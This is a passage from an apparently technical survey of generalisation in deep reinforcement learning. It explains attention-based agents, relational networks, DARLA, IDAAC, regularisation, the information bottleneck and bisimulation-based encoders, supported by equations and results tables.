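2. It computes a weight for every pair of patches, using two small learned matrices. The weights in each row add up to 1, as if each patch divided one vote among all the patches.
3. It adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the ten patches with the most.
4. It passes the positions of those ten patches, and nothing else, to a small network with memory, which chooses the action.

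The part that steers the car therefore receives twenty numbers per frame, none of which is a colour. Gradient descent cannot handle picking the top ten, so Tang and colleagues trained the network's 3,667 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and moves towards the best. They then altered the racing game and tested the agent without further training. They shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars at the sides of the screen, or added a red blob near the car. The baselines were PPO (a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm) and two agents with world models. The scores are averages over 100 episodes.

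| Agent | Original | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model, evolved end to end | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| AttentionAgent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

With new colours, PPO's score fell by 42% and AttentionAgent's by 5%. The red blob hardly affected PPO, so the bias was not needed there. The first world model did badly with the bars and the blob, probably because it was trained to reconstruct the whole image, including details irrelevant to driving. These differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between tracks. But each row appears to describe a single trained agent, so the table gives little information about how much results vary between training runs. Tang and colleagues also concede that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods.

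AttentionAgent failed under harsher changes. When the researchers added a fake second lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove in it. When they replaced the background with random noise, all ten patches it selected were on the noise, and the score fell to −58. The steering network receives no colours, but the voting step does, so new colours can still change which patches are selected. AttentionAgent therefore learned its tolerance of new colours, whereas a policy with no colour input cannot be affected by them.

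Permutation invariance comes closer to an exact guarantee. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, feed each sensory input to its own copy of one small network and combine the results with an attention mechanism. If the combination is a weighted sum of the form Σ w(xᵢ)v(xᵢ), swapping two inputs only swaps two terms, so the total stays the same. Their agent could still do its task when they shuffled its inputs several times in an episode. An ordinary network has separate weights for each input position, so it would have to learn from examples to ignore the order, and even ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders.

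A designer may also know something about how objects relate to each other. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) tested an inductive bias of this kind in Box-World, a game on a 12 × 12 grid of coloured pixels. Each box has a lock, whose colour indicates which key opens it, and most boxes contain another key. One box contains a gem, which is the goal. Each key works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

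Their network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and adds to each vector its position. It then compares every pair of cells, however far apart, with the same learned function:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are learned transformations of the feature vectors, d is the length of k, and softmax converts the scores for each i into weights that add up to 1. Because the same function handles every pair, whatever it learns about matching a key to a lock applies everywhere on the grid. A control agent used extra convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells, instead of the comparisons.

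Both agents trained on levels in which the path to the gem had one to four boxes. On paths of six, eight and ten boxes, the relational agent solved more than 88% of levels. The control agent solved 5% at six boxes and none at eight or ten. Other test levels required a key-lock combination that had occurred in training only on dead-end branches. The relational agent solved 97% of these, and the control agent solved 13%.

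The control agent had also learned the training levels less well (under 75% solved, against more than 98%), which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. If the control agent solved 60% of four-box levels and failed at a constant rate per box, it would still solve about 28% of ten-box levels. The longer paths are a clear case of extrapolation, and they are the strongest evidence here that an architecture can supply what the training contexts lack.

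### Training the encoder before the policy

The designer can also shape the features the policy receives instead of changing its architecture. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal et al., 2017) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for collecting oranges and loses it for collecting apples. In training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. An encoder that learns from reward may merge the fruit and the room into one feature, since "orange in a blue room" predicts the reward perfectly. That feature is useless if the test swaps the rooms.

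DARLA's bias is that separate causes of an image, such as the type of object and the colour of the walls, should have separate features. Such a representation is called disentangled. The method has three stages. An agent first collects images without any reward, and an encoder learns from them. The researchers then freeze the encoder while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on its features. In the last stage they test the policy in new conditions with no further training. The encoder's training maximises

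E[log p(x | z)] − β · D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the image and z the features. The first term is high when a decoder can rebuild the image from the features. The second measures how far the encoder's output, q(z | x), departs from a fixed distribution p(z) in which all features are independent. A large β makes it costly to carry information, which tends to produce a few features that each track one cause.

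In one experiment, the agent had to collect cans and avoid hats. During policy training, these objects appeared only in a green room, and the test put them in a pink one. In another, a robot arm had to reach for an object, first in a simulator with new object colours and camera angles and then in reality. Across tasks and algorithms, the median improvement over the baselines was 2.7 times. Encoders trained on the same images with a weaker penalty, or none, transferred less well, so the additional images do not explain the result. In the can-collecting task, disentanglement also correlated with the test score (r = 0.6).

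The effect of freezing the encoder depended on the algorithm. When Higgins and colleagues let reinforcement learning keep adjusting the encoder, A3C did significantly worse in every test while DQN did very well, a difference they don't explain.

DARLA's first stage, "learning to see", needs more varied data than its name suggests. The encoder was trained on images of every object in both rooms, though not on the test's pairing of hats and cans in the pink room. These images supplied the variety that the policy's training lacked. The approach is still useful because images without rewards are often easy to collect, but the bias only works if someone can collect images in which the relevant causes vary independently.

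### Encoders trained on other data

A pretrained encoder avoids this requirement by learning from a large collection of images unrelated to the task. The designer assumes that features useful for images in general will also be useful for the task. Kirk and colleagues count pretrained language models as the same kind of bias when an agent uses them to interpret instructions, because they build in the knowledge that every goal will be given as a sentence.

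*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares three world models, which an agent uses to plan its actions. Two of them use frozen features from DINO, a pretrained vision network. One groups these features into "slots", one for each object, and the other uses them patch by patch. The third, LeWM, trains its own encoder together with the rest of the model. On the PushT task, when objects changed in appearance, the slot-based model had the highest success rates, the patch-based model's success rate fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, especially LeWM. The paper attributes most of the robustness to the pretrained features that the first two models share.

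Other work finds that dividing the scene into objects has a larger effect. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) tested robot manipulation with new textures, new lighting and added objects. An object-centred encoder, DINOSAUR, clearly outperformed the pretrained encoder DINOv2, which has no object slots, except when objects were added. This is probably because DINOSAUR also passes irrelevant objects on to the policy. One object-centred version beat the alternatives but averaged only 41% success across the changes. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title from a similar comparison. Its real-robot tests used ten attempts per task, so a true success rate of 50% could easily appear as 30% or 70%.

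All three papers measure how robust an encoder's features are to change. Their findings apply to reinforcement learning only if a policy trained by reward uses those features in a similar way, and DARLA's mixed results with an adjustable encoder are a reason for some caution.

### Penalising information about time

The designer can add a penalty to the loss function that discourages the encoder from keeping one particular kind of information, without changing the input or architecture. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) chose information about time. They give an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels can begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and so have the same best first move, yet one takes an agent 24 steps to finish and the other 50. But many algorithms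 also train the network to predict the return, which is lower in the longer level because later rewards are discounted more. The length can't be inferred from the arrangement, so the network has to recognise the level from something like its background colour, which is an unstable feature.

Their method, IDAAC, adds a second network called a discriminator. It receives the encoder's features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first of the pair came earlier. The two networks train against each other:

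1. With the encoder fixed, the discriminator learns to put the observations in the right order. If f₁ and f₂ are the features of the earlier and later observations, its loss is L_D = −log D(f₁, f₂) − log(1 − D(f₂, f₁)).
2. With the discriminator fixed, the encoder learns to make the order impossible to guess. Its loss is L_E = −½ log D(f₁, f₂) − ½ log(1 − D(f₁, f₂)).

(The paper prints the features in the same order in both terms of L_D, which must be a slip because it would give both networks the same objective.) The encoder's loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the discriminator's output is 0.5, a pure guess, and rises to 1.20 when the output is 0.9. The policy network then maximises its usual objective minus α × L_E, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the features do not show which moment came first, they cannot be used to work out how many steps remain.

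Raileanu and Fergus tested the method in Procgen's easy setting, with ten runs per method. The table gives scores relative to PPO. The version without the penalty is otherwise identical, so it also uses separate networks for acting and for predicting the return.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| IDAAC without the penalty | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

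IDAAC as a whole was a large improvement and had the best test result of the methods compared. The time penalty contributed 1.4 points of that improvement, while the spread between runs was about 6. An average difference of that size could easily be chance, although Raileanu and Fergus regard it as a further improvement. The results for individual games are slightly more encouraging, since the penalty raised the average test score in twelve of the sixteen and lowered it in three. The largest proportional gains were in Plunder (from 20.7 to 23.3) and Miner (from 8.6 to 9.5). At most, the penalty has a small benefit on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus expect it to help mainly where the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach and faces levels of different lengths.

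### When the assumption is wrong

In Box-World, by contrast, removing colour hurts the agent. Suppose the agent's key opens two boxes, one containing a red key and the other a dark green one. Pure red and a green of brightness 130 both convert to grey level 76, so the two keys look identical. Only one of them leads to the gem, and the agent has to guess which. With three such choices, its chance of reaching the gem is one in eight, however long it trains.

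The generalisation gap would not reveal the mistake, because the policy would do equally badly in training and test. The designer could detect it by comparing the policy's training return with that of a policy that sees colour. This easy comparison detects any bias that removes something the training task requires, but it cannot detect the removal of something that only the test requires.

An encoder that keeps only the foreground carries this second risk. Kirk and colleagues describe one such method, VAI, which uses unsupervised attention to find the foreground and discards the rest. This is sensible if the background is a video playing behind a robot. Tang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent on a shooting game in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. Near a corner of the room, the agent picked out the wall and changed how it dodged, which kept it from getting stuck. An encoder that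 kept the monsters and fireballs but dropped the room would lose the wall. If the agent trained only in the middle of large rooms, its training return would not reveal the problem.

Biases can also discard information by accident. In DARLA's game, the values of β that separated the causes also made the encoder lose the objects, because the objects occupied few pixels and so contributed little to the reconstruction. Higgins and colleagues saw this in the reconstructed images and fixed it by comparing images using another network's features instead of pixel by pixel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which applies an object-based filter to Atari games, warns that the same can happen if the filter misidentifies or omits an object.

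A designer needs to be more certain of an assumption to build it into the input, by removing information, than to add it to the loss as a penalty. If the time step did matter in some game, the higher return from keeping it could outweigh a penalty as light as IDAAC's, which had a weight of 0.001.

### Why extrapolation needs a specific bias

Kirk and colleagues argue that difficult generalisation, especially extrapolation, requires inductive biases aimed at the particular kind of extrapolation. They base this on Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no algorithm beats another on average across all possible problems.

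For example, two worlds could be identical for friction between 0.5 and 1, the training range, but differ at 0.2, where the right action is to brake in the first world and to steer in the second. Training produces the same data in both worlds, so any algorithm arrives at the same policy. If that policy brakes with probability p at 0.2 and otherwise steers, it is right with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, which averages to one half whatever the algorithm. A bias towards braking helps in the first world exactly as much as it hurts in the second, so only knowledge of which world is real can justify it.

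The argument is weakened by giving both worlds equal weight, because real environments have regularities, such as smooth physics and solid objects, that make some continuations far more likely than others. A broad assumption could therefore help in many real tasks. Kirk and colleagues themselves call a general-purpose method for all extrapolation unlikely, not impossible, and they ask researchers who introduce a bias to say where it would do harm.

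Pretrained encoders are about as broad as a visual bias can be. On PushT they protected the world models against new object colours. But every model in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* failed when the objects changed shape, with or without pretrained features. A block with a new shape moves differently when pushed, and features learned from images contain little about how it will move.

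## Standard regularisation and the preference for simple policies

Designers fall back on standard regularisation when they don't know what will change between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues justify it with a version of Occam's razor, the idea that the simplest model will generalise best.

The argument for simple policies is strong when any feature might change between training and testing. Suppose a policy depends on k features, each has an independent 10% chance of changing at test time, and any change makes the policy fail. The policy then keeps working with probability 0.9^k, which is 73% for three features and 12% for twenty.

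Simplicity also protects against coincidences in a small training set, such as a cloud that happens to hang above every gap the agent must jump. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound that makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ Rad_m(Π) + O(√(log(1/δ) / m))

Here m is the number of training levels and Π is the set of policies that training can choose from. The first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well policies in Π can fit a random pattern of high returns in some levels and low returns in others. The term is smaller when Π contains only simple policies, because they can fit fewer such patterns. The bound assumes that the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

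### What the standard techniques do

Most of these techniques come from supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

- Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for the network's weights. With learning rate α, each update becomes θ ← (1 − αλ)θ − α∇L(θ). Every weight shrinks slightly at each step and stays large only if the original loss L keeps pushing it up. Smaller weights generally make the output change more gradually with the input.
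- Dropout sets randomly chosen activations (the outputs of individual units) to zero during training. The policy cannot rely on one particular combination of features, because any of them may be missing.
- Batch normalisation rescales activations by their mean and variance in the current batch of observations. The same observation gets slightly different features in different batches, and this noise discourages reliance on exact values.
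- An entropy bonus adds a multiple of H(π) = −Σ π(a|o) log π(a|o) to the objective. H is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the policy favours one action only where doing so earns enough return. A more random policy also strays from memorised routes and has to learn what to do elsewhere.
- Early stopping ends training before the policy has memorised too much. The designer can choose the moment by checking the return on levels held back from training.

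Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, gave early evidence for weight decay and dropout. They used different modes of Atari games as contexts and found that both techniques helped the DQN algorithm learn more general features. Part of the benefit they report came from further training in the new mode, which zero-shot generalisation does not allow.

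Early stopping has been studied less. Kirk and colleagues cite work by Ada and colleagues in which early stopping improved results on some benchmarks, but most studies report performance at the end of training. On the usual benchmarks, test return often does not fall late in training, though this may be specific to those benchmarks.

### The information bottleneck

Weight decay and dropout limit what a policy can use only indirectly. The information bottleneck puts a price on information itself:

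maximise E[return] − β · I(O; Z)

O is the observation and Z is the representation, which is partly random because the encoder adds noise. The first term is the usual objective. The mutual information I(O; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O, and β is the penalty per bit, in units of return. For example, a representation that identifies which of 500 equally likely levels the agent is in contains about 9 bits, since log₂ 500 ≈ 9. A representation that shows only whether there is a gap ahead contains at most 1 bit. Memorising the levels is worthwhile only if it increases return by more than the penalty for the extra bits.

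Mutual information is hard to compute for a deep network, so in practice an upper bound replaces it:

I(O; Z) ≤ E[D_KL(p(z | o) ‖ q(z))]

This is the same penalty as in DARLA, and q(z) is again a fixed distribution. DARLA's features also had to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, whereas these only have to support good actions, so the encoder can drop anything that does not affect the return.

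Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, applied this objective to PPO and addressed problems that noise causes in reinforcement learning but not in supervised learning. Dropout, batch normalisation and the bottleneck all add noise to the network. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a noisy policy collects worse data, whereas the examples in supervised learning stay the same. If noise causes a fatal move on 1% of steps, the agent survives a 200-step level only 13% of the time and rarely reaches the coin. Noise also disturbs the predicted returns that the algorithm uses to judge actions, and the correction PPO makes for using data from a slightly older policy.

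Their method, IBAC-SNI, therefore uses noise selectively:

1. The agent collects data with the noise switched off. The encoder passes on its most likely representation instead of a random draw.
2. The algorithm also predicts returns without noise.
3. The policy update is a weighted average of two gradients, one computed without noise and one with it. Only the second has the regularising effect.

Igl and colleagues first tried the method on a grid world with one to three rooms and a new layout in every episode. IBAC-SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts, while agents with other regularisers solved fewer than 3%. It also solved 21% of the three-room layouts, and the other agents solved none. The experiment had no separate test set. It shows that the bottleneck helps an agent learn when it almost never sees the same state twice.

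*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raised β gradually during training, so that the policy always received a useful signal while the encoder discarded more and more. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the resulting policy coped with physical parameters more than ten times larger than in training. It extrapolated without a bias aimed at that particular change, probably because much the same balancing rule works across a wide range of values. Igl and colleagues similarly expect compression to help in most environments because features such as physical laws stay the same, though they concede that it does not guarantee robustness when the data change.

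### Comparing the techniques on CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the standard techniques. They trained the IMPALA network on 500 CoinRun levels, and without added regularisation it solved only 80% of new levels.

| Technique | Setting | Improvement in generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Best at a probability of 0.1 | Noticeable, but smaller than with weight decay |
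| Weight decay | Best at a weight of 0.0001 | Noticeable |
| Batch normalisation | After every convolutional layer | Significant |
| Higher entropy bonus | Above the usual 0.01 | Among the two largest |
| Random actions | Replace the agent's choice with probability ε | About the same as the entropy bonus |
| Weight decay, batch normalisation and data augmentation together | | Slightly larger than with any of the three alone |

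Agents with dropout, random actions or a higher entropy bonus trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with weight decay, so the comparison is not quite equal. The extra training may explain why randomness helped so much here despite the harm that Igl and colleagues describe. Random actions also take the agent to positions that its own policy would avoid, which adds variety to the data. Cobbe and colleagues expect less benefit in games that are already random.

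A policy trained with a large entropy bonus may also remain partly random. Its score then depends on whether the evaluator samples actions from the policy or always takes the most probable one, an issue that *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) raises for Procgen.

Combining techniques gave only a small gain on CoinRun, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the techniques address similar causes of poor generalisation. Suppose each of three techniques alone removed a third of the generalisation gap. Together they would leave (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the gap if they worked on separate causes, but two thirds if they all worked on the same cause. The CoinRun result is closer to the second case. The obvious candidate for a shared cause is the memorisation of individual levels, which all of the techniques make harder.

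But the techniques may also interfere with each other. Igl and colleagues found that adding dropout or batch normalisation to an agent with weight decay and data augmentation lowered its test score on CoinRun. Batch normalisation lowered it most, although Cobbe and colleagues' best combination had included it. This may be because batch normalisation rescales the activations however small the weights are, so shrinking the weights no longer makes the function simpler. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) also found that batch normalisation changes the size of the weights, while random actions do not. The techniques may therefore reduce the same overfitting in different ways, some of which conflict.

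Adding IBAC-SNI to the same starting agent, which already used weight decay and data augmentation, raised the test score significantly, so more regularisation could still help. Without weight decay and data augmentation, IBAC-SNI sped up learning, but the test score later fell, so early stopping would have helped.

### Why larger networks generalise better

Larger networks generalised better than smaller ones in experiments on Procgen, so the kind of simplicity that helps a policy generalise is not a matter of having few parameters. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA by up to four, which gives roughly sixteen times as many parameters, and test performance improved significantly. On CoinRun, a deeper and wider version called IMPALA-Large also beat the original, though even larger networks brought diminishing returns.

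Song and colleagues investigated why. In their experiments, one part of each observation depends on the state in the same way in every level, while the other part depends on it in a level-specific way. In the simplest version, the policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation. They replaced K with a product of several matrices, K₀K₁…K_j, which cannot represent any new policy because the product is itself a matrix. The extra layers still narrowed the generalisation gap and gave the resulting matrix a smaller norm. The added parameters had changed which of the many successful policies training found, an effect called implicit regularisation.

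Another experiment removed the stable part of the observation, so that an agent could succeed only by memorising levels. The larger networks memorised fewer levels. The three-layer network, with 600,000 parameters, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, could memorise two but not five, and IMPALA-Large, with 823,000, could not memorise even two.

Occam's razor is compatible with these results if simplicity refers to the function a network computes rather than to its number of parameters. But it gives little guidance on which network to choose without a way to measure that simplicity. Song and colleagues found that several measures from the theory of supervised learning had very little power to predict the generalisation gap. Size alone is not a reliable guide either. Image-recognition networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, trained on 100 CoinRun levels, all scored 10 in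 training but 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 in the test.

More recent work suggests that it matters where in the network the parameters are. IMPALA turns its final feature maps into one long vector, and the layer that reads this vector holds 84% of the standard network's 626,256 parameters. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) averages each map to a single number instead. Its largest network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on Procgen test levels with 35% fewer parameters. Part of this gain probably comes from an inductive bias, because averaging makes the policy less sensitive to where an object is on the screen. The benefit was largest in games where the camera does not follow the agent. IMPALA had an advantage, especially early in training, in CoinRun and Ninja, where the camera does follow the agent.

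In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) then varied the image size from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. With averaging, the widest network's generalisation gap fell from about 0.30 to 0.23 as resolution rose, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. A simple preference for less information would imply a larger gap, because a sharper image gives a policy more details to memorise. The network's best test score was 0.674, against 0.527 for IMPALA, whose scores declined at the highest resolutions. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects. A policy can therefore benefit from a detailed input if the network compresses it, although training at the highest resolution took about 2.7 times as long as at the standard one.

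There is less evidence on normalisation. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found layer normalisation essential for strong encoders in simulated running tasks, but those results are about learning the tasks, not performing in new contexts.

### When the unstable feature is simpler

Suppose each of 500 training levels contains a fork, and the agent can find the correct branch by tracing the passages. The program that generates the levels also adds a marker, which is red if the exit is to the left and blue if it is to the right. A policy that memorises the levels, one that follows the marker and one that traces the passages are all perfect in training. A preference for simple policies correctly rules out memorisation, but it also favours following the marker over tracing the passages. In the test the marker's colour is random,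 so the policy that follows it chooses the correct branch only half the time.

A linear version of the example, simplified from Song and colleagues' experiments, shows how weight decay makes this choice. Let the right action be a number s. The layout supplies s, while the marker supplies c × s in training, where c is the strength of its signal. The policy's action is w₁ × layout + w₂ × marker, which is right in training whenever

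w₁ + c·w₂ = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Light weight decay selects the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is

w₁ = 1 / (1 + c²) and w₂ = c / (1 + c²)

If the marker's signal is three times as strong as the layout's, w₁ is 0.1 and the marker contributes 90% of the action. Reversing the marker at test time changes the action to 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, which is in the wrong direction. More training levels would not help, because the equation is the same in all of them.

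The result is different if the misleading signal is specific to each level. Suppose each of n levels shows its extra copy of s in a different pixel, at the same strength as the layout. To use these copies, the policy needs a separate weight for each pixel, while one weight on the layout works in every level. Weight decay then sets the layout's weight to n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one level and 0.998 for 500. It therefore suppresses features that work in only one level, but not features that work in every training level and fail in the test.

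The information bottleneck has a related weakness, because its penalty can be the same whether the encoder gets the correct branch from the marker or from the layout. The branch is one bit of information either way. Training will probably settle on whichever cue is easier to learn. In a classification experiment by Igl and colleagues, the training data contained two patterns, and the bottleneck was better than other regularisers at finding the one that also appeared in the test data. However, its advantage came when the misleading pattern had more variants, so the stable pattern was also the simpler one.

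Song and colleagues found that real policies do use such signals. Their agent, trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, relied heavily on the on-screen timer and score, and an agent that saw only these still reached the training target. When they covered them during training, the average test return rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The timer is less simple than the marker, because the agent must also memorise what to do at each moment, but it is much easier to read than the changing scenery. Covering the timer and score was an inductive bias, which the researchers could apply only after discovering what the agent was using.

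If held-out levels came from the same program, the marker would be reliable there too, so early stopping and tuning on those levels would not help. The gains on CoinRun and Procgen do not address this case for the same reason. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many policies may fit the observed data, but few capture the true mechanisms of the environment.

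Adding training levels where the marker is wrong would provide the missing information. If the marker is wrong in 10% of all training levels, and the only reward is 1 for taking the correct branch, a policy that follows the marker earns 0.9 on average and one that traces the passages earns 1. Training then favours tracing the passages, unless the penalty for the extra complexity is more than 0.1.

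## Learning invariances from several training contexts

An agent can learn from lost reward not to follow a misleading marker in a maze, but it loses no reward in training by using a feature that is merely irrelevant. Suppose a robot trains in a room with blue walls and in an otherwise identical room with red walls. Its policy could use a separate rule for each colour and still earn the highest possible return in both rooms, but neither rule would apply in a room with yellow walls.

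Methods that learn invariances compare the contexts directly. The objects and the right actions match across the two rooms but the wall colour differs, so the method can learn to ignore the colour. An extra term in the loss can penalise the encoder for giving matching situations different features, even if the policy already acts correctly in both. The designer does not have to name the wall colour or even know that it varies. The features keep any property that matters to the task, because situations that differ in it have different consequences. Direct comparison could in principle work with far fewer colours than domain randomisation, which needs enough of them to make one general rule easier to learn than many separate ones. However, it is difficult to determine how many contexts are needed.

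Everything depends on what counts as a match.

### Block MDPs

The usual formal setting is the block MDP, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has hidden states, actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a), a reward function and an emission function q(x | s), which gives the probability of each observation x in hidden state s. A hidden state can produce many observations, but each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state.

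Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended the definition to several contexts by giving each context its own emission function and keeping everything else the same. In their example, a robot washes the dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper changes every image, but the dishes, the dirt on them and the effects of the robot's actions stay the same. The extended setting is a contextual MDP in which the context changes only the observations.

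Because each observation can come from only one hidden state, an ideal encoder can map every image to its state and so ignore the wallpaper. The assumption fails if the same image can come from different states. For example, if a lit lamp means the dishwasher is running in one kitchen but has finished in another, no encoder can recover the state from a single image.

Some distractions also move by themselves, such as a video playing behind a robot. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use a version called the exogenous block MDP, in which the hidden state has two parts, the task-relevant state s and the noise ξ:

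p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

The noise ξ evolves independently of the agent's actions and affects neither the reward nor s. Here the ideal encoder keeps s and discards ξ.

### Comparing situations by their future rewards

Nobody knows the ideal encoder in advance, so we need another way to tell whether two observations share a state. Bisimulation, an idea from computer science, does this by comparing the consequences of actions. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Wallpaper doesn't affect whether states are bisimilar, because the definition involves only rewards and transitions.

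Exact equality is too strict in practice, since a difference of 0.001 in the reward would separate two states completely. The bisimulation distance measures how different they are instead. For a given policy it is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · W(P(· | x), P(· | y))

Here r(x) is the expected immediate reward, P(· | x) is the distribution of next states and γ is the discount factor. Turning one distribution into another involves moving probability between states. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest possible sum of the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance d between the two states.

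For example, let γ be 0.9. Observations A and A′ show the same situation against different backgrounds, and B shows a different situation. None of them gives an immediate reward. The next step ends the episode, with a reward of 1 after A or A′ and 0 after B. The endings after A and A′ are at distance |1 − 1| = 0, and those after A and B are at distance |1 − 0| = 1. Therefore

d(A, A′) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

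d(A, B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

A and A′ count as the same even if almost all their pixels differ, and A and B are far apart even if only a few do. If an observation C led to either ending with equal probability, turning A's distribution into C's would mean moving half the probability a distance of 1, so d(A, C) would be 0.45.

The values of two observations can also differ by at most the distance between them, where an observation's value is the discounted return the policy can expect from it. A has a value of 0.9 and B has a value of 0, so here the difference in value equals the distance.

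The original definition takes the largest difference over all actions instead of following one policy. Luo and colleagues prove that it gives observations that differ only in noise a distance of zero. The version for a given policy is easier to compute, but their proof for it assumes the policy already ignores the noise. Suppose the current policy makes a mistake in A′ because of the background and ends with a reward of 0 instead of 1. The distance between A and A′ is then 0.9, and an encoder that matches this distance will preserve information about the background. This problem should shrink as the policy improves, because an optimal policy gets the same reward in both.

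### Training an encoder to match the distance

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the distance into a training method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and pairs it with a shuffled copy, so that each pair (i, j) combines two unrelated moments.
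3. It updates the policy with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which also adjusts the encoder.
4. It updates the encoder φ to reduce the loss below.
5. It updates a model that predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

The encoder's loss is

J(φ) = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))²

where z = φ(x) is the features, ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and P̂ is the model's prediction. The loss is zero when the distance between the features equals the estimated bisimulation distance. If the encoder placed A and A′ 0.3 apart and the other estimates were correct, the loss would be 0.3² = 0.09, and training would pull the two together. If it placed A and B only 0.5 apart, the loss would be (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, and training would push them apart.

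The model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, because W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, then has a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

DBC has no decoder, so it avoids DARLA's difficulty with small objects. An object of any size matters only through its effect on present and future rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted across the background, DBC's returns held steady while those of the other methods began to fall. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the rest. These comparisons show that DBC can learn despite distractions, but the agents trained with the same kind of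 background used in the evaluation. In a stricter test, the researchers trained the policy with the circles and then ran it with natural videos in the background. They concluded from its returns that the encoder had learned to ignore the background, whatever it contained.

Another experiment used a realistic motorway simulator, in which clouds, sunlight and the colours of other vehicles are irrelevant. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove an average of 179 metres, against 123 for SAC without an added representation loss and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method that trains features to predict rewards and next features. DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's on average, though it drove further. Each method had three runs. The experiment measured how well each method learned a single driving task, so it is evidence more about learning from complicated images than about new contexts.

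Because DBC keeps only what affects the reward, its features may not suit another task. Zhang and colleagues expect an encoder trained for walking to work for running, which depends on much the same variables, but not for picking up objects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise describes bisimulation in general as well suited to a known reward but less suited to a task that is unknown or may change. Researchers still use bisimulation when the reward is known. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for instance, adds a bisimulation loss to a world model so that irrelevant visual features do not disturb planning.

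### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Two situations can require the same behaviour but give different rewards. Suppose two game levels each require action a and then action b, and each correct action earns a reward of 1 in the first level and 3 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the bisimulation distance between the two starting positions is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while the distance from the start of the first level to the midpoint of the second is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. An encoder trained on these distances would place the start of the first level closer to the midpoint of the second, where the right action is b, than to the start of the second, where the right action is also a.

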